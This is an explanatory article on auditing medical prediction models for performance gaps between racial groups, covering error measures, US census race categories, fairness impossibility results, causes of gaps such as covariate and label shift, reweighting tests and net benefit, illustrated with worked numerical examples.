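# Auditing Medical AI for Performance Gaps Between Racial Groups, and the Problem of Defining the Groups

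## What an audit compares: models, error measures and racial categories

A fairness audit of a medical AI system is a planned comparison of how the system performs, or what it recommends, across groups of patients. In the United States, the groups are most often racial, and their names come from the categories on hospital and government forms. Researchers and hospitals run these audits because a good average can hide bad results for some patients. The central concern of the systematic review *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* is that a model can keep an acceptable overall score while its rate of missed disease differs substantially between groups.

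An audit needs a measure of performance and a set of groups to compare. Statisticians supply the measures, but the groups come largely from the administration of American civil rights law, whose aims had little to do with medicine.

### The models and the decisions they inform

The oldest kind of medical AI is the risk score, which calculates a probability from items in a patient's record, such as age, diagnoses and laboratory results. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* separates diagnostic models, which estimate the chance that a disease is present now, from prognostic models, which estimate the chance that it will develop. ADNEX, the running example in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024), is a diagnostic model that estimates before surgery the probability that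 a woman's ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can consult the score when they choose between a conservative and a more extensive operation.

An image classifier takes a picture, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of a mole, and returns a score for each finding that its developers trained it to detect. A hospital can use the scores to decide which X-rays a radiologist reads first.

A language model takes ordinary text as input and produces it as output. Given a nurse's note on a patient who has just arrived in the emergency department, it might recommend how soon a doctor should see the patient. Because the answer is prose, an auditor has to turn it into something countable, such as whether the model recommended a scan, before making any comparison.

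### Error measures from one table

A score has to become a yes or a no before anybody can act on it. The threshold is the score above which the model flags a patient for action. Take 1,000 invented patients, of whom 200 have a disease, and a model that flags 250 of the 1,000:

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 | 100 | 250 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 700 | 750 |
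| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The outcome rate, or prevalence, is the share of patients who have the disease. If 200 of 1,000 patients have it, the rate is 20%. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom the model flags. If it flags 150 of the 200, its sensitivity is 75%, and its false negative rate, the share of ill patients it misses, is 25%. The false positive rate is the share of healthy patients whom the model flags, here 100 of 800 or 12.5%. Clinicians often quote the complement, specificity, which is 87.5%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who are ill, 150 of 250 or 60%.

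Now divide the same patients into group A, with 750 people, and group B, with 250.

| Measure | Everyone | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Share flagged | 25% | 26% | 22% |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 80% | 60% |
| False negative rate | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 62% | 55% |

A performance gap is the difference between two groups in one stated measure. Here the gap in sensitivity is 20 percentage points and the gap in false positive rate is zero, so an auditor who looked only at false alarms would find nothing wrong. A sensitivity of 80% against 60% sounds milder than the equivalent statement that the model misses disease twice as often among ill patients in group B. Unlike sensitivity and false positive rate, the share of patients flagged can be computed without knowing who is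 ill. Researchers call it demographic parity when this share is equal across groups. Closing the gap in one measure can open a gap in another.

Van Calster and colleagues argue that the threshold should be chosen on medical rather than statistical grounds. Suppose that advanced surgery brings a gain G to a woman with a malignant tumour and a harm H to a woman with a benign one. For a patient whose probability of malignancy is p, surgery is worthwhile on average when p × G exceeds (1 − p) × H, which happens when p is above H / (G + H). If the gain is nine times the harm, the threshold is 1/10, the figure that experts often recommend for ADNEX. This means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. Discussions with clinicians from several countries produced thresholds from 5% to 40%, equivalent to accepting at most 19 false positives per true positive at the low end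 and 1.5 at the high end. An auditor who tests a single threshold is therefore testing one of several defensible medical judgements, and a gap at one threshold may shrink or vanish at another.

Two further measures don't require a threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Suppose two ill patients score 0.8 and 0.4, and three healthy patients score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair an ill patient with a healthy one. The ill patient scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. ADNEX reached 0.91 in a test on 894 women, 434 of whom had malignant tumours.

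The AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients. As Van Calster and colleagues point out, dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but decisions based on the scores would then steer even women at extreme risk away from advanced surgery. Checking calibration, the agreement between predicted risk and the observed frequency of the outcome, exposes this fault. If a model gives 100 patients a risk of 20% each, about 20 of them should turn out to be ill. If 20 of 100 such patients are ill in group A and 30 of 100 in group B, the model is well calibrated for group A but understates the risk in group B, which has 1.5 times as many cases as predicted.

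For general use, Van Calster and colleagues recommend AUROC, a calibration plot, a plot of the scores of patients with and without the outcome, and a measure of clinical utility, which weighs the harms of false positives and false negatives. They are less favorable toward measures based on yes-or-no classifications, because these can give a good score to a model whose probabilities are wrong. In an audit, for example, a model that flagged every patient would have a sensitivity of 100% in both groups, so the audit would find no gap in sensitivity.

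### The choices that make up an audit

An auditor has seven things to settle, and the order matters because each choice limits the ones after it.

1. The auditor names the decision that the model informs, which determines which kind of mistake does more harm.
2. The population is the set of patients, hospitals and years that the audit covers.
3. The label is the recorded outcome that the auditor scores the model against, and it may differ from the patient's true condition.
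4. The groups are the categories of patient to compare, along with a rule for people who fit several or none.
5. The measure should match the mistake that matters most for the decision.
6. The threshold should be the one that clinicians would use, or a range if they disagree.
7. Finally, the auditor states how large a gap would prompt action, preferably before seeing the results.

A poorly chosen label can undermine every later step. The scoping review *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* describes a well-known case in which a health-care model used costs as the label for future health needs. Black patients had historically had less access to care, so the label understated how ill they were. The model's overall performance looked high, and nobody noticed the problem until after deployment.

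Deciding which patients to include in an audit can also be difficult. *Evaluating the Performance and Potential Bias of Predictive Models* includes an audit of models for detecting transthyretin cardiac amyloidosis, a disease in which protein deposits stiffen the heart. The researchers grouped patients by self-identified race or ethnicity because minority patients already faced disparities in the diagnosis of this disease. Two of the models, which read ultrasound scans of the heart, could not produce a score for some patients, so the researchers ran a further analysis that gave those patients a score of zero. This is a sensible check because patients without a score, like those with a score of zero, get no alert.

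Sample size often determines which racial groups an audit compares. *Comparison of Machine Learning Algorithms Identifying Children at Increased Risk* is about models that predict which children will enter out-of-home placement. Asian children, Native American children and children of other or unknown race had fewer than 20 placements in total, so the researchers compared only Black and White children. They had good reason, because estimates from so few cases are imprecise. In the invented example, group B contains 50 ill patients, and the 20-point gap in sensitivity has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 35 points. With only 20 ill patients, a sensitivity of 60% would be uncertain by more than 20 points in either direction. But an audit that leaves out the smallest groups cannot report how well a model works for them.

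Audits vary more in their measures and thresholds. The same researchers avoided picking a threshold by averaging performance over every threshold with a specificity of at least 90%, which left the final choice to the people who would deploy the model. Van Calster and colleagues reject such partial measures because, they argue, these mix the quality of the ranking with an unstated judgement about how serious errors are. A chest X-ray audit by Glocker and colleagues, described in *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, fixed one threshold for each model instead of averaging over many. It set that threshold at a false positive rate of 20% over all patients and compared the groups there, as would suit a hospital that applies the same threshold to everyone.

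The use of sensitivity is also disputed. GUIDE, a set of guidelines on race in clinical prediction, advises against using measures that vary with prevalence to look for bias, and *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* gives sensitivity and specificity as examples of such measures. An auditor who followed this advice would rely mainly on calibration and AUROC. But auditors are unlikely to stop using sensitivity, because it directly reflects how often a model misses a diagnosis, and missed diagnoses harm patients.

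### Where the US categories come from

Every US census since the first, in 1790, has recorded race in some form (Contreras, 2026, *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline*). The present categories are much newer. In 1977 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House agency that coordinates federal statistics, issued Statistical Policy Directive No. 15 so that all agencies would classify people the same way. New duties to enforce civil rights laws were a large part of the motive. The government needed data to monitor access to housing, education and employment for populations that had experienced discrimination (Office of Management and Budget, 1997, *Revisions to the Standards for the Classification of Federal Data*).

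The 1997 version of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) standards has five categories for race: White, Black or African American, Asian, American Indian or Alaska Native, and Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander. A separate question on ethnicity has two answers, "Hispanic or Latino" and "Not Hispanic or Latino". *Revisions to OMB's Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024) merges the two questions into one with seven categories: the original five, Hispanic or Latino, and a new Middle Eastern or North African category. Agencies have until September 2029 to change their forms, according to Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026), so both schemes are in use.

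These are coarse groups. "Asian" in the 2024 standard covers people with origins in Central, East, Southeast and South Asia, so it includes both Korean and Pakistani patients. The standard also asks agencies to collect more detail by default. Narrower categories within a coarse group, such as Korean, are granular groups.

Both versions disclaim any biological meaning. According to the 1997 notice, the categories "are not anthropologically or scientifically based", though the same paragraph mentions their use in medical research. They can still be used to audit whether a hospital's software serves some groups worse than others, because that question is close to the one they were made for. It is less clear that they suit questions about who gets which disease.

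The counts also depend on how the government asks about race and processes the answers. Contreras reports that the number of Americans who gave two or more races rose from 9 million in 2010 to 33.8 million in 2020, and that the Census Bureau attributes a substantial share of the increase to changes in question design, coding and processing. The race question may soon be dropped from the ten-yearly census. In September the Census Bureau (2026) proposed restricting the census's demographic questions, on the principle that the count should be "colorblind". Other federal surveys could still ask about race.

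### What "race" can mean in a patient's file

The word "race" can refer to several different things, as a hypothetical patient shows. A woman born in the Dominican Republic ticks both "Black or African American" and "Hispanic or Latino" on a form. This is her self-reported race, the category or categories a patient chooses from those offered. The hospital's software accepts only one entry, so a clerk enters "Hispanic". This becomes her recorded race, the category in the file, regardless of who entered it or how. The doctor who examines her takes her to be Black, which is her race as perceived by others.

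Under the 1997 standard, which defines ethnicity narrowly, she is Hispanic or Latino. In ordinary speech, ethnicity refers to shared culture, language or national origin, so she might answer "Dominican". Racial categories correspond only loosely to genetic ancestry, which is a person's descent from past populations as estimated from DNA. A laboratory might estimate hers as a mixture of West African, European and Indigenous Caribbean.

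The best way to define the groups depends on the audit's question. If an auditor suspects that staff treat some patients worse because of their race, perceived race is the most relevant measure. If the concern is a gene variant that affects how a drug works, ancestry is more relevant, and a test for the variant is better still. Most audits have to rely on the race listed in patients' records. The Office of Management and Budget prefers that people report their own race, but when that isn't possible, it allows a report by someone who knows the person, a match with existing records, or an observer's best judgement. A single column in a hospital database may contain entries from all four sources, and errors are more common for some groups than for others.

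### Why a social category can go with health

People sort one another into racial groups, and the sorting has affected where they could live, what work they could get and how clinicians treat them. Those conditions affect the body whether or not the categories have any basis in biology. In a roughly similar way, officials drew postal districts for delivering letters, but a postcode predicts a good deal about its residents' health because income, housing, pollution and access to doctors differ between districts.

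*Role and Use of Race in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models* (Were, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which a model for predicting death in hospital performed better for Black patients once its developers added data such as location, income, wealth, language and education. Evidently, some of what might otherwise be attributed to race was information about patients' circumstances. Were and colleagues conclude that nobody should assume a biological cause when a model's results differ by race. Genetics can still contribute in particular diseases, because some inherited variants are more common in some ancestral populations, but a racial category on a form is a poor guide to who carries them.

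### Race as a grouping variable and race as an input

Race can be a grouping variable in the audit, an input to the model, or both. To use it as a grouping variable, the auditor sorts patients by race after the model has produced its scores, then computes sensitivity or calibration for each group. When race is an input, the model uses it along with other data to compute the scores.

Most of the public controversy has been about inputs. Were and colleagues describe a long-used equation for kidney function that included a correction for race. It overestimated kidney function in Black patients and delayed their referral to specialists. A calculator for the chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean gave lower chances to Black and Hispanic women, which discouraged them from attempting labour and made another caesarean more likely.

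A model that does not use race can still miss more disease in one racial group than in another. Auditors need patients' race to detect this, so a hospital that deleted race from all its records could not check. Race can also reach a model through another variable. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* warns that some lung function results have already been adjusted for race before a model receives them. Race is even harder to keep out of language models, because a clinical note that begins "45-year-old Black man" makes race an input whether or not anyone intended it.

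## What a performance gap shows in theory

A performance gap between two racial groups does not by itself show whether the model is at fault. When a disease is more common in one group than in the other, even a model that estimates every patient's risk correctly will almost always perform unequally on some measure, and part of the gap follows mathematically from the difference in disease rates.

### The arithmetic of unequal outcome rates

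*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), by the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, gives the best-known form of this arithmetic. The paper studies scores that predict whether defendants will reoffend, but the arithmetic also holds for diseases.

Take N patients, of whom a share p have the outcome. The model flags a share of these ill patients equal to its sensitivity, which gives N × p × sensitivity true positives. For every true positive there are (1 − PPV) / PPV false positives, where PPV is the positive predictive value. Dividing the number of false positives by the N × (1 − p) healthy patients gives the false positive rate (FPR):

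FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × sensitivity

Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a PPV of 50% in each of two groups of 1,000 patients, but the outcome rate is 10% in one group and 30% in the other.

| | Low-rate group | High-rate group |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 100 | 300 |
| Ill patients flagged | 80 | 240 |
| Healthy patients | 900 | 700 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 80 | 240 |
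| False positive rate | 8.9% | 34.3% |

A healthy patient in the high-rate group is almost four times as likely to get a false alarm. Retraining the model cannot close this gap while sensitivity and PPV stay equal across the groups, unless the model stops flagging healthy patients altogether. The gap is smaller when the groups' outcome rates are closer together. With rates of 10% and 11% and the same sensitivity and PPV, the false positive rates would be 8.9% and 9.9%. An auditor who found a 15-point gap in that case would have to look for another cause.

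In *Inherent trade-offs in the fair determination of risk scores* (2016), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result about scores before any threshold is applied. They considered three conditions: the scores are calibrated within each group, ill patients have the same average score in both groups, and healthy patients have the same average score in both groups. All three can hold together only if the groups have the same outcome rate or the model predicts perfectly, giving every ill patient a score of 1 and every healthy patient a score of 0.

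If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its outcome rate, p. The average score of healthy patients is then [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − the average score of ill patients). Suppose two groups have outcome rates of 10% and 30%, and ill patients average 0.6 in both. Healthy patients must then average 0.04 in the first group and 0.17 in the second.

Demographic parity requires a model to flag the same share of patients in each group. Even a model that made no mistakes would fail this test, because it would flag 10% of one group and 30% of the other. Auditors can choose from many such criteria. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in May 2026, found 63 fairness metrics in 42 studies. Only 19 were designed for health care, and others came from work on reoffending or credit scoring.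 An auditor who computes enough of these metrics for two groups with different outcome rates is bound to find a gap on at least one.

### Four ways in which groups can differ

An auditor may know that some gap is inevitable without knowing which one to expect. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) worked out which gaps to expect from the best possible predictor. For each combination of inputs, this model returns the true share of patients with those inputs who have the outcome. More data or better software could not improve it, although more informative inputs could. Pfohl and colleagues considered one version that includes the patient's group among its inputs and one that does not. In both cases, the auditor sorts patients by group.

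Their framework starts from the direction of cause and effect. In some prediction problems the inputs help to cause the outcome, as smoking and high blood pressure help to cause heart attacks. Groups can then differ in two basic ways:

- Under covariate shift, the groups have different inputs, but patients with the same inputs have the same risk. For example, one group might be older and have higher blood pressure, while two people of the same age and blood pressure are equally likely to have a heart attack whichever group they belong to.
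- Under outcome shift, the inputs are distributed alike, but the same inputs carry different risks because of something that nobody recorded. Two children with the same age, medication and history of asthma might face different risks of an attack if one lives beside a motorway, and children in one group might live beside motorways more often.

In other problems the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms and marks on a scan. Two further possibilities arise:

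- Under label shift, the disease is more common in one group but looks the same wherever it occurs. Tuberculosis might be three times as common in one group and still leave the same marks on an X-ray.
- Under presentation shift, the disease is equally common but looks different. Inflamed skin that is red on a pale patient can look purple or brown on a dark-skinned one, so a model that relies on redness would read the two differently.

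Real groups can differ in several of these ways at once, which Pfohl and colleagues call complex shift. They assume that unobserved factors, such as living conditions, vary between groups, and they do not treat group membership itself as a cause of the inputs or the outcome.

### Why correct risks produce unequal errors

A small example shows how covariate shift can give a faultless model a large performance gap. Suppose a heart attack model's inputs divide patients into a low-risk type, of whom 10% have a heart attack, and a high-risk type, of whom 50% do. These risks are the same in two racial groups, but one group is younger, so only 20% of its patients are high-risk, compared with 50% in the older group. The model gives every patient the correct probability, and doctors treat anyone whose risk is above 20%.

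| Per 1,000 patients | Younger group | Older group |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients, all flagged | 200 | 500 |
| Heart attacks among them | 100 | 250 |
| Heart attacks among low-risk patients, all missed | 80 | 50 |
| Sensitivity | 56% | 83% |
| False positive rate | 12% | 36% |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 50% |

The model misses 44% of heart attacks in the younger group and 17% in the older group, although it treats patients with the same risk alike. The gap arises because a larger share of the younger group's heart attacks happen to people whose estimated risk was low.

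Label shift works differently. Suppose two equally large groups have tuberculosis rates of 10% and 30%, and in both groups a mark on an X-ray appears in 80% of patients with the disease and 10% of patients without it. A model that does not know the group gives the same score to everyone with the mark. If doctors act on the mark, sensitivity is 80% and the false positive rate is 10% in both groups. But 47% of patients with the mark are ill in the low-rate group, compared with 77% in the high-rate group. The model's single score, 67%, is therefore too high for the low-rate group and too low for the high-rate group.

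Adding the group as an input corrects both scores. But if doctors treat only patients whose risk is above 50%, they will now treat nobody in the low-rate group and everyone with the mark in the high-rate group. The gap in sensitivity rises from zero to 80 points because the model has become more accurate.

Pfohl and colleagues worked out which of two fairness criteria, sufficiency and separation, the best predictor is guaranteed to meet in each setting. Sufficiency requires that patients with the same score have the same observed frequency of the outcome in every group, so that the calibration curves coincide. Separation requires that scores have the same distribution among ill patients in every group, and likewise among healthy patients, which makes sensitivity and false positive rate equal across groups at any threshold.

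| How the groups differ | Sufficiency, group not an input | Sufficiency, group an input | Separation, group not an input | Separation, group an input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Outcome shift | No | Yes | No | No |
| Label shift | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Presentation shift | No | Yes | No | No |
| Complex shift | No | Yes | No | No |

"No" means that the criterion is not guaranteed, though it could still hold by coincidence in a particular dataset. Equal error rates are guaranteed in only one of the ten cases, and only if the model does not use the group. A model that uses the group can always achieve equal calibration. None of the settings guarantees that the best predictor will be equal across groups on every measure.

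Unequal calibration is therefore better evidence of a faulty or incomplete model than unequal sensitivity is. But equal calibration is weak evidence of a good model, because a model that gave every patient their group's average risk would be calibrated in each group but useless for deciding whom to treat.

Leaving the group out of the inputs makes little difference if the group can be predicted almost perfectly from the other inputs. The best predictor without the group then behaves like the best predictor with it, whichever kind of shift is present.

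### Testing whether a variable explains a gap

An auditor rarely knows which kind of shift is present, but Pfohl and colleagues propose a comparison that can help. The auditor picks a variable, reweights the whole population so that the variable has the same distribution as in the group of interest, and recomputes the model's performance. If the model performs the same on the reweighted population as on the group, the variable accounts for the performance gap between the group and the population.

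In the heart attack example, the natural variable to try is risk type. The two groups together contain 1,300 low-risk and 700 high-risk patients. To match the older group, the auditor weights each patient by the share of patients of that risk type who belong to the older group. The weight is 500 / 1,300, or 0.38, for low-risk patients and 500 / 700, or 0.71, for high-risk patients. The weighted population is half low-risk and half high-risk, like the older group. Its sensitivity rises from 73% to 83%, matching the older group's, so the mix of risk types explains the whole difference.

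Suppose instead that some unrecorded exposure had raised the rate of heart attacks among the older group's high-risk patients from 50% to 70%. The positive predictive value would be 70% in that group but 64% in the reweighted population. From the remaining six-point gap, the auditor could conclude that patients with the same inputs have different risks in the two groups, and that something is missing from the model.

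The auditor can also reweight by the label or by the model's score. Reweighting by the label accounts for gaps under label shift if the model does not use group membership. Reweighting by the score tests whether equal scores mean equal risk in every group, which is another way to check for sufficiency.

Pfohl and colleagues first tried the method on simulated data, where they had set the causes themselves. For each kind of shift, they generated 70,000 cases, trained models on 50,000 and tested them on the other 20,000. The results generally matched the theory. Reweighting by the inputs removed the gaps only under covariate shift or when the group could be inferred from the inputs. Adding the group as an input improved prediction in every setting except those two. Where prediction improved, sensitivity and specificity did not both improve, and often one rose while the other fell.

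They then used Californians' records from the American Community Survey, a US Census Bureau survey, to predict whether a working adult earned more than $50,000 a year and whether a person on a low income had public health insurance. Differences in the inputs explained much of the racial gap in performance for income but generally not for insurance, where adding race and ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group. These data are not clinical, and nobody knows their true causal structure, so the results show that the method runs on real records but don't confirm that it finds the right explanation.

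Choosing which variable to reweight by takes judgement. Pfohl and colleagues recommend basing the choice on knowledge of the causes at work, which can be hard to obtain. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) instead used an algorithm to search for subgroups of patients on whom clinical risk models performed differently. Most of the subgroups it found combined three or more variables. Age, sex, blood pressure and Killip class (a grade of heart failure after a heart attack) recurred across models, but the subgroups changed with the measure of performance. If racial groups differ in such combinations, an auditor who reweights by age alone may leave much of a performance gap unexplained.

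A more serious danger is that reweighting can hide a badly fitted model, as Pfohl and colleagues warn. A model might give poor predictions for people with very high blood pressure because its training data included few of them. If very high blood pressure is more common in one racial group, that group will get worse predictions. Reweighting by blood pressure will make the gap disappear, since the model is equally bad for such patients in every group. The auditor might then conclude that the gap is inevitable, even though better training data would have reduced it. Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend using the reweighted comparison alongside the ordinary one.

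The method also assumes that the data represent the patients on whom doctors will use the model. One of the simulations broke this assumption. Healthy people in both groups had an 80% chance of entering the data, but ill people had a 50% chance in one group and a 25% chance in the other, as might happen if one group had less access to hospitals. A true risk of 20% then looks like 13.5% in the first group and 7% in the second. A model trained and audited on such data could appear perfectly calibrated in both groups while understating risk in both, and more so in the group with less access. Biased labels, which the next section covers, can cause a similar failure.

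### Rankings within and between groups

The choice of summary measure can mislead auditors even when the data are good and the explanation for the gap is plausible. AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients, but auditors usually compute it separately in each group, so they don't compare patients from different groups.

Suppose group C has one ill patient with a score of 0.9 and one healthy patient with a score of 0.6. Group D has an ill patient at 0.5 and a healthy patient at 0.2. The AUROC is a perfect 1 within each group. But a hospital that could treat only two patients and chose them by score would treat both patients from group C, one of them healthy, and send the ill patient from group D home.

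One remedy is the cross-group AUROC, which takes the ill patients from one group and the healthy patients from another. In this example it is 1 when the ill patients come from group C and 0 when they come from group D. With k groups there are k² AUROCs, including those within groups, so five racial groups would give 25. Wang, Hong and colleagues, in *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* (2026), proposed a single figure for each group instead. Their group-level AUROC covers every pair of an ill and a healthy patient in which at least one belongs to the group.

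Wang and colleagues applied it to PREVENT, a set of equations that predict a person's ten-year risk of a cardiovascular event from clogged arteries. The test data came from the health records of 166,088 Americans, 1.8% of whom went on to have such an event. They also calculated a group-level version of the concordance index, a measure similar to AUROC that accounts for when events happen.

| Group | AUROC within group | Group-level AUROC | Concordance within group | Group-level concordance |
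|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.785 | 0.710 | 0.769 | 0.840 |
| Black | 0.772 | 0.790 | 0.777 | 0.765 |
| White | 0.773 | 0.789 | 0.776 | 0.767 |

PREVENT's performance barely differs within groups. At the group level, it performs worst for Asian patients by AUROC but best by concordance. The same reversal appears for Hispanic patients, whose group-level AUROC was 0.710, against 0.785 for non-Hispanic patients, while their concordance was 0.841, against 0.775. Differences in follow-up time might explain this, because concordance compares a patient who had an event only with patients who were followed for longer. Until someone explains the reversal, these numbers are a poor basis for judging how well PREVENT works for Asian or Hispanic patients.

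The new measure also doesn't show who is harmed by a bad ranking. In the example of four patients, the group-level AUROC is 0.67 for both groups, although the ranking harms only one patient, who belongs to group D. And a gap between groups doesn't prove that the ranking is wrong. In the heart attack example, every score is correct, yet the cross-group AUROC, counting ties as half, is 0.86 when the ill patients come from the older group and 0.60 when they come from the younger one.

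*Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* recommends comparing AUROC within groups and advises against the cross-group versions for now, citing a lack of clear motivation, detailed instructions and clinical testing. That advice predates the work of Wang and colleagues, but the PREVENT results give little reason to change it. If a hospital has fewer places than patients and allots the places by score, an auditor still has reason to look at how patients from different groups rank against each other, though a direct count of who would get a place is probably easier to interpret.

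### Overall scores that group scores cannot rebuild

In the same example, the AUROC is 1 within each group but 0.75 across all four patients, because the ill patient scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of an ill and a healthy patient. The overall AUROC is therefore not any average of the group AUROCs.

Statisticians call a measure collapsible if its value for a whole population is a weighted average of its values in the subgroups. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) gives an example in which the odds ratio, a measure of how much a treatment changes the odds of an outcome, is not collapsible. A drug has an odds ratio of 0.166 in men and 0.167 in women but 0.26 in everyone together, so it looks weaker overall than in either sex.

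Sensitivity is collapsible if the auditor weights each group by its number of ill patients. In the previous section's example, a sensitivity of 80% among 150 ill patients and 60% among 50 gives 75% overall. The false positive rate is also collapsible when weighted by the number of healthy patients, as is positive predictive value when weighted by the number of flagged patients. AUROC is not collapsible in this way because the overall figure includes pairs of patients from different groups, which are missing from the figures for individual groups.

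The overall AUROC can also be higher than the AUROC in every group. In the heart attack example, the AUROC is 0.72 in the younger group, 0.74 in the older group and 0.75 in the two together. Part of the overall AUROC then comes from ranking patients in a high-risk group above patients in a low-risk one, which doesn't help a doctor choose between two patients in the same group. So an auditor should not treat the overall AUROC as the standard for each group, and a hospital that picks the model with the highest overall AUROC may get one that isn't the best at ranking patients within any group.

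### Counting the benefit and harm of decisions

AUROC, sensitivity and calibration all describe predictions. None of them takes account of how much good a correct decision does or how much harm a wrong one causes. Net benefit is a measure that does:

Net benefit = sensitivity × p − (1 − specificity) × (1 − p) × w

Here p is the outcome rate and 1 − specificity is the false positive rate. The weight w is the odds at the threshold t, t / (1 − t). At a threshold of 10%, w is 1/9, so nine false positives cancel out one true positive. The result is true positives per patient minus a deduction for false positives.

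A model is worth using only if it does better than both treating everyone and treating no one. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models* (2026) therefore subtracts the net benefit of the better alternative from that of the model. Suppose the threshold is 10% for groups A and B from the previous section, where sensitivity was 80% and 60%. Per 1,000 patients, the model's net benefit is 149 in group A and 109 in group B, while treating everyone has a net benefit of 111 in both. The model helps group A, but group B would do slightly better if doctors ignored it and treated everyone, which sensitivity alone would not show.

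In other cases net benefit makes a gap look less alarming. At a threshold of 20%, the heart attack model has a sensitivity of 56% in the younger group and 83% in the older, and a net benefit per 1,000 patients of 75 and 188 respectively. Much of the difference in net benefit exists because the older group has more heart attacks to prevent. In the younger group the best alternative to the model is to treat no one, which has a net benefit of zero, so the model adds 75. In the older group treating everyone has a net benefit of 125, so the model adds 63. By this standard the younger group gains more from the model, despite its lower sensitivity.

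Of the 63 fairness metrics in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, only subgroup net benefit was designed to measure clinical usefulness. It applies the net benefit formula to each group, using that group's own outcome rate. The review describes the metric as particularly relevant but in need of more testing. Thirty-three of the 63 metrics depend on a threshold, which researchers often chose without a clinical reason.

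Net benefit can also mislead, because it normally assumes that a correct treatment helps everyone equally. *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness* (2026) examines what happens when this assumption fails, using SCORE2, a cardiovascular risk score, to decide who should take cholesterol-lowering drugs. At an illustrative threshold of 3%, using the score had the higher net benefit for one sex, and treating everyone had the higher net benefit for the other. The choice that looked best for the whole population would have been wrong if men gained more than 2.16 times as much as women from a correct treatment. The evidence suggested a ratio of 1.87, not far below that. The same problem could arise between racial groups if, for example, one group had less access to follow-up care and so benefited less from a correct diagnosis.

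A fuller method is to model the whole chain of decisions and their results. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* did this for UTICalc, which estimates the chance of a urinary tract infection in feverish young children to help doctors decide whether to take a urine sample by catheter. The developers had replaced race as an input with the duration of the fever and any history of infection. This significantly narrowed the gap in sensitivity between Black children and others. It also changed the advice from no catheter to a catheter for 27 of 112 Black children, and from a catheter to no catheter for 35 of 180 other children. But the gap in expected utility, a score based on the costs of care, did not change significantly.

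The researchers conclude that fairer predictions did not lead to fairer outcomes, but their evidence is weak. The estimated gap in utility fell by more than half, from 0.015 to 0.007, and a study of fewer than 300 children could easily fail to confirm a real change. Dollar costs are also a rough substitute for the harm a catheter or a missed infection does to a child. The study does establish that a gap in sensitivity and a gap in benefit are different quantities, so an auditor has to measure both.

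### Harm from gaps that theory predicts

A performance gap that theory predicts can still be unacceptable. A missed heart attack harms the patient just as much whether or not a theorem predicted the gap. If missed diagnoses do the most harm in a group that already has worse health, the model may add to that group's disadvantage even though it is as accurate as its inputs allow.

Forcing the error rates to be equal can make matters worse. To raise sensitivity in the younger group from 56% to 83%, doctors would have to treat 500 of its 800 low-risk patients, 450 of them unnecessarily. The net benefit to that group would fall from 75 per 1,000 patients to 12.5. Lowering sensitivity in the older group instead would mean missing more of its heart attacks. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, a summary from THIS Institute, a health-care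 research institute in Cambridge, says that in practice equalising often worsens performance for the groups that a model served well instead of improving it for the others.

Better information is a more promising remedy. A predictor is the best possible only for a given set of inputs, and perfect prediction is one of the exceptions identified by Kleinberg and colleagues. Suppose a new blood test could divide the low-risk patients in both groups into a quarter whose risk is 34% and three quarters whose risk is 2%. Doctors using the same 20% threshold would then find 93% of heart attacks in the younger group and 97.5% in the older one. The gap would shrink from 28 points to about four without either group having to give anything up. An auditor who had dismissed the original gap as statistically inevitable would have had no reason to ask for the test.

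Explaining a gap also doesn't justify its cause. If reweighting by blood pressure removes a racial gap, blood pressure may still differ between the groups because of housing, income or poor access to doctors. Pfohl and colleagues assume in their analysis that predicting as accurately as possible for every group serves fairness, but they say that nobody should take this for granted. In their view, fairness depends on what happens to patients under a policy that uses the model and is not a property of the model itself.

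An accurate model can cause the harm it predicts. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) showed that models with good calibration or ranking after deployment can still make patients worse off, through what they call harmful self-fulfilling prophecies. For example, a model might predict poor survival after surgery for a certain kind of patient, perhaps because such patients used to get worse aftercare. If surgeons then stop operating on these patients, more of them die and the prediction looks correct. An audit of calibration by race would not detect this harm.

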